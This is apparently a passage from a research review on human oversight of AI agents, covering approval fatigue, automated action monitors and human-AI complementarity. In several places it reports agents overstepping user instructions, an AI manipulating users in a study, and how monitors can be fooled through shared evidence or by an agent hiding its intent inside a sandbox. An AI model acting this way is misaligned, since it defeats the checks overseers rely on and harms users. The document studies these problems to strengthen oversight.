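Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much it matters to correct errors during the work. Suppose that at each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If nobody corrects errors, the run has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If there is also a 25% chance at each step that someone finds and corrects an existing error, the chance of survival rises to about 60%, but a person who reads only the finished work cannot make those corrections.

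### Code that passes its tests

People can run software to see whether it works, which they can't do with a ledger. But passing a test shows only that a program does what the test checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether programmers would check more than whether the tests passed.

The study's 36 participants each completed six short tasks in the programming language Python. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, edit, run or ask the agent about before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

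One task was to calculate how much each club member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds as well. If a member had an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the total should have been zero, but the code gave $50. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. To find it, a participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

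Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they have checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is what people do to check, such as reading the code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect. A participant who tested a cancelled charge, got the right answer and confidently handed over the billing code with the defect still in it would show perceived and behavioural oversight but not effective oversight.

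| Tasks with a silent defect in which participants… | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

The last row includes two fixes that people reached without testing a specific risk. Most participants did some extra checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

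Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. People seem to have known when they had checked more than usual without knowing whether they had checked enough.

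Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that more time would have helped the others. Those who caught it also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by keyboard activity could easily reward people who miss defects.

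Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback probably contributed to the improvement in the second round. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and one said that this made them suspect a trap. By contrast, programmers at work may not learn about a silent defect until it causes trouble.

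Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap, because participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%.

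The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. Success also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the billing error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes held back to back. The overall success rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often programmers miss defects in general. The gap between confidence and success is more useful, because average confidence was high for every task, including the timetable.

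### Approval fatigue

A person can also check an agent's actions while it works. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because these actions don't happen until the user approves them. But people who have to approve many actions tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

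People who approve almost every request may still be checking carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect checker approves 99.9% of all requests. How people respond to requests they should refuse is more informative than their overall approval rate.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

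Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. People who get through 50 requests may also differ from those who see fewer. Even so, with a refusal rate of 13.6%, real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

Some users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking for permission more often can therefore reduce supervision of an agent if it annoys users into turning the requests off.

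### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues see approval fatigue as part of a wider process in which "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that a person overseeing an agent has to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and understand the work well enough to judge it. Current agents make this difficult because they produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and users are expected to supervise them while doing their own jobs. Users also get less practice at the work because the agent does it.

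Mitchell and colleagues add that the process may reinforce itself. Tired users approve work more readily. If developers treat approval as a sign of quality when they train the next version, training will favour output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Such output gives users even less reason to look closely.

The claim about attention has good support, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests. That decline happened within a single session, though, and a break might reverse it. Some evidence also suggests that design matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently will object when they can see what the agent intends to do.

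Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Exposure is high, as Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. But Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's own reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. Participants also got better at checking in the second round, so overseeing an agent does not always make people worse at it.

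The feedback loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, which makes the loop plausible, but they do not measure it in agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will not need oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training agents on the approval of inattentive users could make them harder to oversee.

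Users appear to adapt how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

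Less flattering explanations also fit the figures. Users who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, and people who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption rates do not measure how many errors users missed.

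People also need feedback to adapt well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI systems. The teams could let an AI answer questions without review or mute it, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of their choice. Quiz players find out at once whether an answer was right. If an agent's only errors are ones that go unnoticed, its recent record seems perfect, so relying on recent accuracy, though sensible, would lead its user to stop checking.

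### How much review does reliability cost?

An organisation can make up for an unreliable agent by having people review more of its work. Wang and colleagues cite a study called READY, which compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability, however, required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

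A simple calculation shows what drives the cost. Let a be the agent's accuracy alone, s the share of tasks that people review, picked at random, and c the share of errors they correct in the work they review. If they leave correct work alone, then

reliability = a + s(1 − a)c

Suppose the agent gets 65% of tasks right and the target is 76%. If reviewers correct every error in the work they review, they need to review 31% of it. If they correct only 39% of those errors, the success rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, they need to review 81%. At that rate, even reviewing everything would raise the share of tasks done right to only about 79%.

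Review costs less when people choose the right tasks to check. If the agent could identify its own errors perfectly, reviewers would need to look at only 11% of the work to correct all of them. Two equally accurate systems can need very different amounts of review if one is better at indicating which of its results are doubtful. This may explain the gap in READY, and it makes an agent's ability to stop and ask worth money to the organisation that uses it.

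### From approving steps to monitoring runs

If people approve nearly everything, developers can let software do the routine checking and save human attention for a few difficult cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. A second AI agent decides whether to allow any action outside the sandbox.

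In an example with 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. The reviewing agent instead approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asks the user about the other three. With three questions instead of 720, the user has more time to think about each one.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between users or tasks may explain some of the gap.

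Automated checks make mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite a project's history. Anthropic advises against substituting the check for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The experiment with 1,053 testers does not contradict this advice, because it measured ordinary rather than careful review.

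Keeping a person as a second check may add little if they review commands as the testers did. In that experiment, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of these. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to catch.

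Adding more automated monitors can run into the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approved payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them used a source of evidence the monitors shared. If several monitors read the same false invoice, their agreement is little more reliable than one monitor's approval.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent never checks. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for such deception, including monitoring the agent's written reasoning.

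These checks also judge whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is correct. The faulty billing code would pass, since writing it is an ordinary file edit. Fewer approval requests may give the programmer more time to test refunds, but she still has to think of doing so. Some researchers are working on monitors that could help with this. In one test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a monitor reads the record of a session without seeing the user's later feedback, and has to identify what needs checking and the relevant evidence.

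Monitoring takes attention too. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to. If one goes wrong, he has to work out what it has been doing, much as Bainbridge's operators did when they had to take over a plant without knowing the current state of the process. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

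His exception fits the main argument for keeping some approvals, which is that people can't always undo an error they find later. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include four, few enough for a person to consider properly. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Codex, letting low-risk actions run and stopping higher-risk ones for review. But even a reversible error gets undone only if somebody notices it. The agent that renamed its account, for example, could have changed the name back at any point while it waited for 81 turns.

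## When does adding a person improve the result?

A radiologist who reviews an AI's reports removes some of its errors, but she adds errors of her own when she changes reports that were right. Let p be the share of reports the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors she corrects and f the share of correct reports she wrongly overrides. In 1,000 reports, she removes 1,000 × p × c errors and adds 1,000 × (1 − p) × f. Her review reduces the total only if

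p × c > (1 − p) × f

Review improves the result only when the AI's error rate is above f / (c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct reports the reviewer overrides. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and overrides 3% of correct reports, the break-even error rate is 3/63, or about 4.8%.

| Per 1,000 reports | AI wrong on 5% | AI wrong on 1% | After a shift: AI wrong on 20% |
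|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors she corrects (c) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of correct reports she overrides (f) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors by the AI alone | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| Errors she removes | 30 | 6 | 80 |
| Errors she adds | 28.5 | 29.7 | 24 |
| Errors after review | 48.5 | 33.7 | 144 |

If the AI errs on 5% of 1,000 reports, the reviewer changes about 58 of them, for a net gain of 1.5 correct reports. If it errs on 1%, the same reviewer more than triples the number of errors. To reduce errors in that case, she would have to override fewer than about 0.6% of the AI's correct reports, or six in 990.

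Now suppose a new scanner raises the AI's error rate to 20%. She corrects only 40% of the errors, because the unfamiliar images are harder for her too, or because she still trusts a machine that used to be reliable, as many participants in the heart-sound experiment did. She removes 56 more errors than she adds, so her review helps far more than before, but 144 errors remain. That is worse than she would do without the AI if she reads 90% of these images correctly on her own (100 errors), but slightly better if she reads 85% correctly (150 errors). The hospital can't know whether the pair does better than she would alone unless it has measured how well she reads the new scanner's images without the AI.

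To beat the unassisted person, the pair also needs the AI to lead her to correct more of her own errors than it causes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show formally that complementarity depends on how well the person and the AI correct each other. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can prevent a joint gain because people stop correcting it, so that c falls along with p.

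### Hard cases are often hard for both

It is tempting to estimate a pair's safety by multiplying two error rates. If the AI is wrong on 5% of images and the radiologist on 10%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5%, or 5 in 1,000. But a blurred image or a subtle fracture is likely to defeat both of them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images are hard:

| | 900 easy images | 100 hard images | All 1,000 |
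|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 18 (2%) | 32 (32%) | 50 |
| Radiologist wrong | 45 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 100 |
| Both wrong | 0.9 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, and neither reader has influenced the other, yet they both fail on the same image nearly four times as often as multiplying those rates would give. The radiologist is right on only 63% of the images the AI gets wrong, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. This limits c even before automation bias lowers it further.

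If q is the person's error rate and r the correlation between the two sets of errors, then

share both get wrong = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In the table, r is only about 0.2. If it were 0.41, both would be wrong on about 32 images.

That last figure comes from a real test. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. A pool of 416 people answered them, and the majority verdict of three people counted as the human answer to each question. The human answers were right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

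A second AI would have been a worse backup than a person, because Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to make the same errors (a correlation of 0.60).

Showing people the AI's suggestions increased the overlap. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The next table shows c and f, calculated from the published figures with the raters' answer taken as final.

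| Per 1,000 questions (AI alone: 653 right) | People without help | People shown candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors they got right (c) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Share of correct AI answers they got wrong (f) | 23.7% | 16.4% |
| AI errors corrected | 127 | 71 |
| Correct AI answers replaced | 155 | 107 |
| Final answers right | 625 | 617 |

People who saw the candidates were less likely to spoil a correct answer, but they also made nearly 50% fewer useful corrections. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. They would have done better choosing at random, even though they could not see how Sonnet had ranked the answers. Wrong answers that the model ranks highly apparently appeal to people too. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not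 prove that the candidates caused the change.

### What 106 experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published the largest review of the evidence. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

| Human-AI system compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
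|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI help usually improved people's work, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. The loss came from systems in which the AI was stronger than the person.

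The review condition explains only part of this split. A better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, but in the experiments with fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, so p was the same. Adding people lowered accuracy by 4 points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds, so the difference must lie in c and f. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

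The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. A plausible reason for the difference is that the AI can fill in the routine parts of a text or picture while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that helps. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

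These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models. Results varied greatly between experiments, which makes the average a poor forecast for any one system. The review excluded tasks that people and AI can only do together, because it needed separate scores for people working alone and AI working alone.

### Tests with newer models

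*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test in which more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. On the questions held back for testing, the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%.

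The gain was tiny partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers could have added only about nine percentage points. The other reason is that the rule could not identify those questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Help from the model did not solve this. On the questions where the model was least confident, people alone were right 28.4% of the time. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised this to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues tested laypeople, so experts might do much better, especially on questions that demand specialist knowledge.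 The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

In the later study by Shi and colleagues, accuracy had more room to improve. Always choosing correctly between people's answers and Sonnet's would have raised it from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and type of help. For each one, they reported whichever routing rule scored best on the test questions, which overstates how well the rules work. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

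Conversation may work better than advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Chatting with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and chatting with a weaker model, which scored 39% alone, raised it by 16. In both cases, the pair did better than either the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

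Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who didn't. Those who received the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have produced.

This is the best recent evidence that a person and an AI can produce answers neither would reach alone. The two experiments also used different tasks and different AI systems, so they do not isolate the effect of conversation. A chat also gives the model more than one attempt, so some questions it "could not solve" may have needed only a second try. Both models were old by 2026, and people might add less to the work of a stronger one.

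### Do learned combinations carry over?

An organisation could combine the person's and the AI's judgements in a weighted sum instead of leaving the decision to a reviewer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, presented in July 2026, tested such weights on forecasts of world events and predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

Weights learned from other topics did worse than weights learned from the topic itself on nine of 14 topics. Many of the differences were small, but for experiments on immigration attitudes and on race and ethnicity, the average squared error was between six and seven times as large with weights from other topics. For questions about closing prices, they roughly halved the error, perhaps because there was more data to learn them from.

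The study also proves when someone can safely use an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. Under its assumptions, a weighted sum that is certain to beat the person alone exists only if

γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise. If the errors are independent or tend to cancel out, γ is zero or negative, and any AI with some minimum of information will help. If the errors tend to coincide, an expert can tolerate only a slight overlap, less than a novice can, because her judgements contain little noise and v is small.

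The correlation between human and model errors was 0.22 for the social science experiments and 0.96 for the forecasts. The second figure is hard to interpret, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human forecasts also had a larger squared error than answering 50% every time would have. Cautiously combining human and model answers reduced the squared error by about 3% on the experiments but brought no measurable gain on the forecasts. Telling the model to reason differently from people, or to correct for their mistakes, rarely made the errors cancel out.

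### Which cases should a person see?

The review condition can hold for some cases and not others. An AI that is wrong on 5% of cases overall may be wrong on 1% of those it is sure about and 40% of those it is unsure about. Like the deferral rule, this suggests letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about and giving people the rest.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) tested this idea on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, which could not search, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers recalibrated its estimates.

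The researchers first measured how often 1,501 people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, the AI's own verdict would have been no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to always follow the AI. The researchers used these results to design ways of sharing the work, then tested five of them on new participants.

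| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| Person, shown the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% |
| Person, shown one of three levels in place of the exact estimate | 72.5% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise person alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise person shown the estimate | 74.9% |

A person who saw the AI's estimate for every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone. Giving people only the statements the AI was unsure about worked better than either arrangement. Showing them the AI's estimates for those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The gain was presumably small because an estimate close to 50% provides little information.

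People's main mistake was to trust themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's estimate properly would have added only 0.1. In an earlier experiment, radiologists judged their own ability well but trusted the AI too little, so a remedy that works for amateurs may not suit professionals.

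The paper also calculates results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. Alone, it would get 86.4% of statements right. A person who saw its estimate every time and made every decision would get 83.0%. The best division of labour would get 86.7%, only 0.3 points more than the model alone. People would handle 13.9% of the statements under that division, compared with 45.5% when working with GPT-4o.

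These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The answer key also contains mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, they found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels. The design's dependence on calibrated confidence is a more serious limit for other uses, because confidence may not stay calibrated when conditions change.

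### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Average accuracy treats every error as equally serious, and it can be measured only where there is a correct answer to compare with. An organisation can therefore have good reason to keep a person involved even if that does not raise average accuracy, though each reason needs its own evidence.

**Rare disasters.** If H is the harm from an error that the person removes and h the harm from one that she adds, the condition becomes

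p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × h

Suppose an AI makes one disastrous error in 10,000 cases. A reviewer catches half of such errors but wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, causing a minor error each time. In 10,000 cases, she prevents half a disaster on average and causes about 100 minor errors, so her work is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 200 times as bad as a minor error. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than an unnecessary repeat scan.

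People may also know something the AI does not. Campagner and colleagues discuss "broken leg" cases, named after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. Such cases are uncommon, so a person who is invaluable in them can still lower average accuracy.

This argument depends on the reviewer catching disasters, and her record on ordinary errors doesn't establish that she would. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Testing that requires planted cases that resemble the feared disaster, in realistic numbers and at normal working speed. If people caught 25 of 50 such cases, the true catch rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. The test should also include an automated check for comparison and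 count any overrides that cause disasters, as happened aboard the USS Vincennes.

Some decisions depend on people's values and can't be checked against a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot's reply is cruel or how much risk a patient should accept. Xu and colleagues argue that such judgements need human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI can't reliably determine what people want. People may also reasonably prefer that a person make certain decisions, even if those decisions are less accurate.

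For these decisions, p, c and f have no agreed values, so an organisation would need different evidence. It would need to show that its reviewers' judgements reflect those of the people affected, that reviewers apply them consistently, and that the judgements remain the reviewers' own. If reviewers record a view and then usually abandon it after seeing the AI's answer, the values in the final decision may come mostly from the AI.

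**Contestability.** Someone who is refused a loan or a job may want a person to hear their side, give reasons and change the decision if it was wrong. A person can do this by reviewing only appeals, which can also give better results than reviewing every case. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of all decisions but in 20% of those that people challenge. With c at 60% and f at 3%, a reviewer corrects 120 errors in every 1,000 appeals and adds 24. If she reviewed every decision, she would add more errors than she corrected.

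The number of successful appeals is weak evidence that an appeals process works, because it leaves out people who never appealed. An organisation would need to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions to find out how many wronged people did not appeal, and whether this was more common in some groups. It would also need independent checks on rejected appeals. A reviewer who sees only the AI's score and stated reasons has little basis for reaching a different decision, so it matters whether she can examine new evidence and how often it changes her mind.

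## Which designs make handovers and checking more reliable?

A reviewer improves an AI's results only if she corrects enough of its errors without changing too many of its correct answers to wrong ones. Designers can try to help her do both by changing what she sees, when she sees it and how she practises. They can also redesign the AI so that less depends on her.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing targets errors that a person could have spotted but accepted without much thought. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose.

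*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. With cognitive forcing, participants had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

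| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI still did much better. Overall, forcing made no real difference. We can estimate from the figures that people under forcing were right on about 67% of the pictures the AI got right, against 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. This is a rough calculation from small differences, but it suggests that forcing suits weak AIs better than strong ones.

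Later results are mixed. Answering first did not help the doctors whose heart-sound AI was failing. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged images for skin cancer before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but it fell on every image the AI got wrong. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), physicians working without AI did a debiasing exercise. They believed it had helped, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

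Asking people to put more effort into responding to a good warning can fail to make it more effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them to a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. People with no protection followed the AI's steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure.

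How well people check an AI's work also depends on the question they are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so polling users is an unreliable way to choose between such designs.

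Skilled people still have good reason to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Even physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Answering first preserves a doctor's own opinion and gives her hospital a record of how often she and the AI disagree, though it doesn't show which of them is right.

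### Explaining the answer

An AI's explanations help people check its reasoning only if they know enough to find the flaw in a bad explanation. Otherwise, explanations mostly make the AI more persuasive.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of AI explanations on 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Given those effects, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. A hospital that tested only average accuracy would therefore adopt them, and its staff would become worse at catching the AI's errors.

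The skin study found a similar pattern among laypeople, whose accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI gave a correct diagnosis and explained it. According to DHInsights, their accuracy fell by 21.1% when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with an explanation, and by 14.6% when it gave a wrong diagnosis alone. The explanations made the drop larger, but most of it came from the wrong diagnosis itself. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, presumably because they could compare its reasoning with what they already knew.

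The format matters for specialists too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Showing where the AI is weak

A single accuracy figure, such as 80%, does not tell people which answers to reject. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested more specific information with 272 people, who used personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

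Some participants saw the AI's confidence in each answer, while others saw how often it had been right about similar people. To group similar people, the researchers trained a simple second model, a decision tree, on the AI's record of right and wrong answers.

The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that the extra figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The table shows how the information changed the odds of following the wrong answers, compared with seeing only the answer.

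| What people saw | Decisions right | Odds of following, figure low | Odds of following, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

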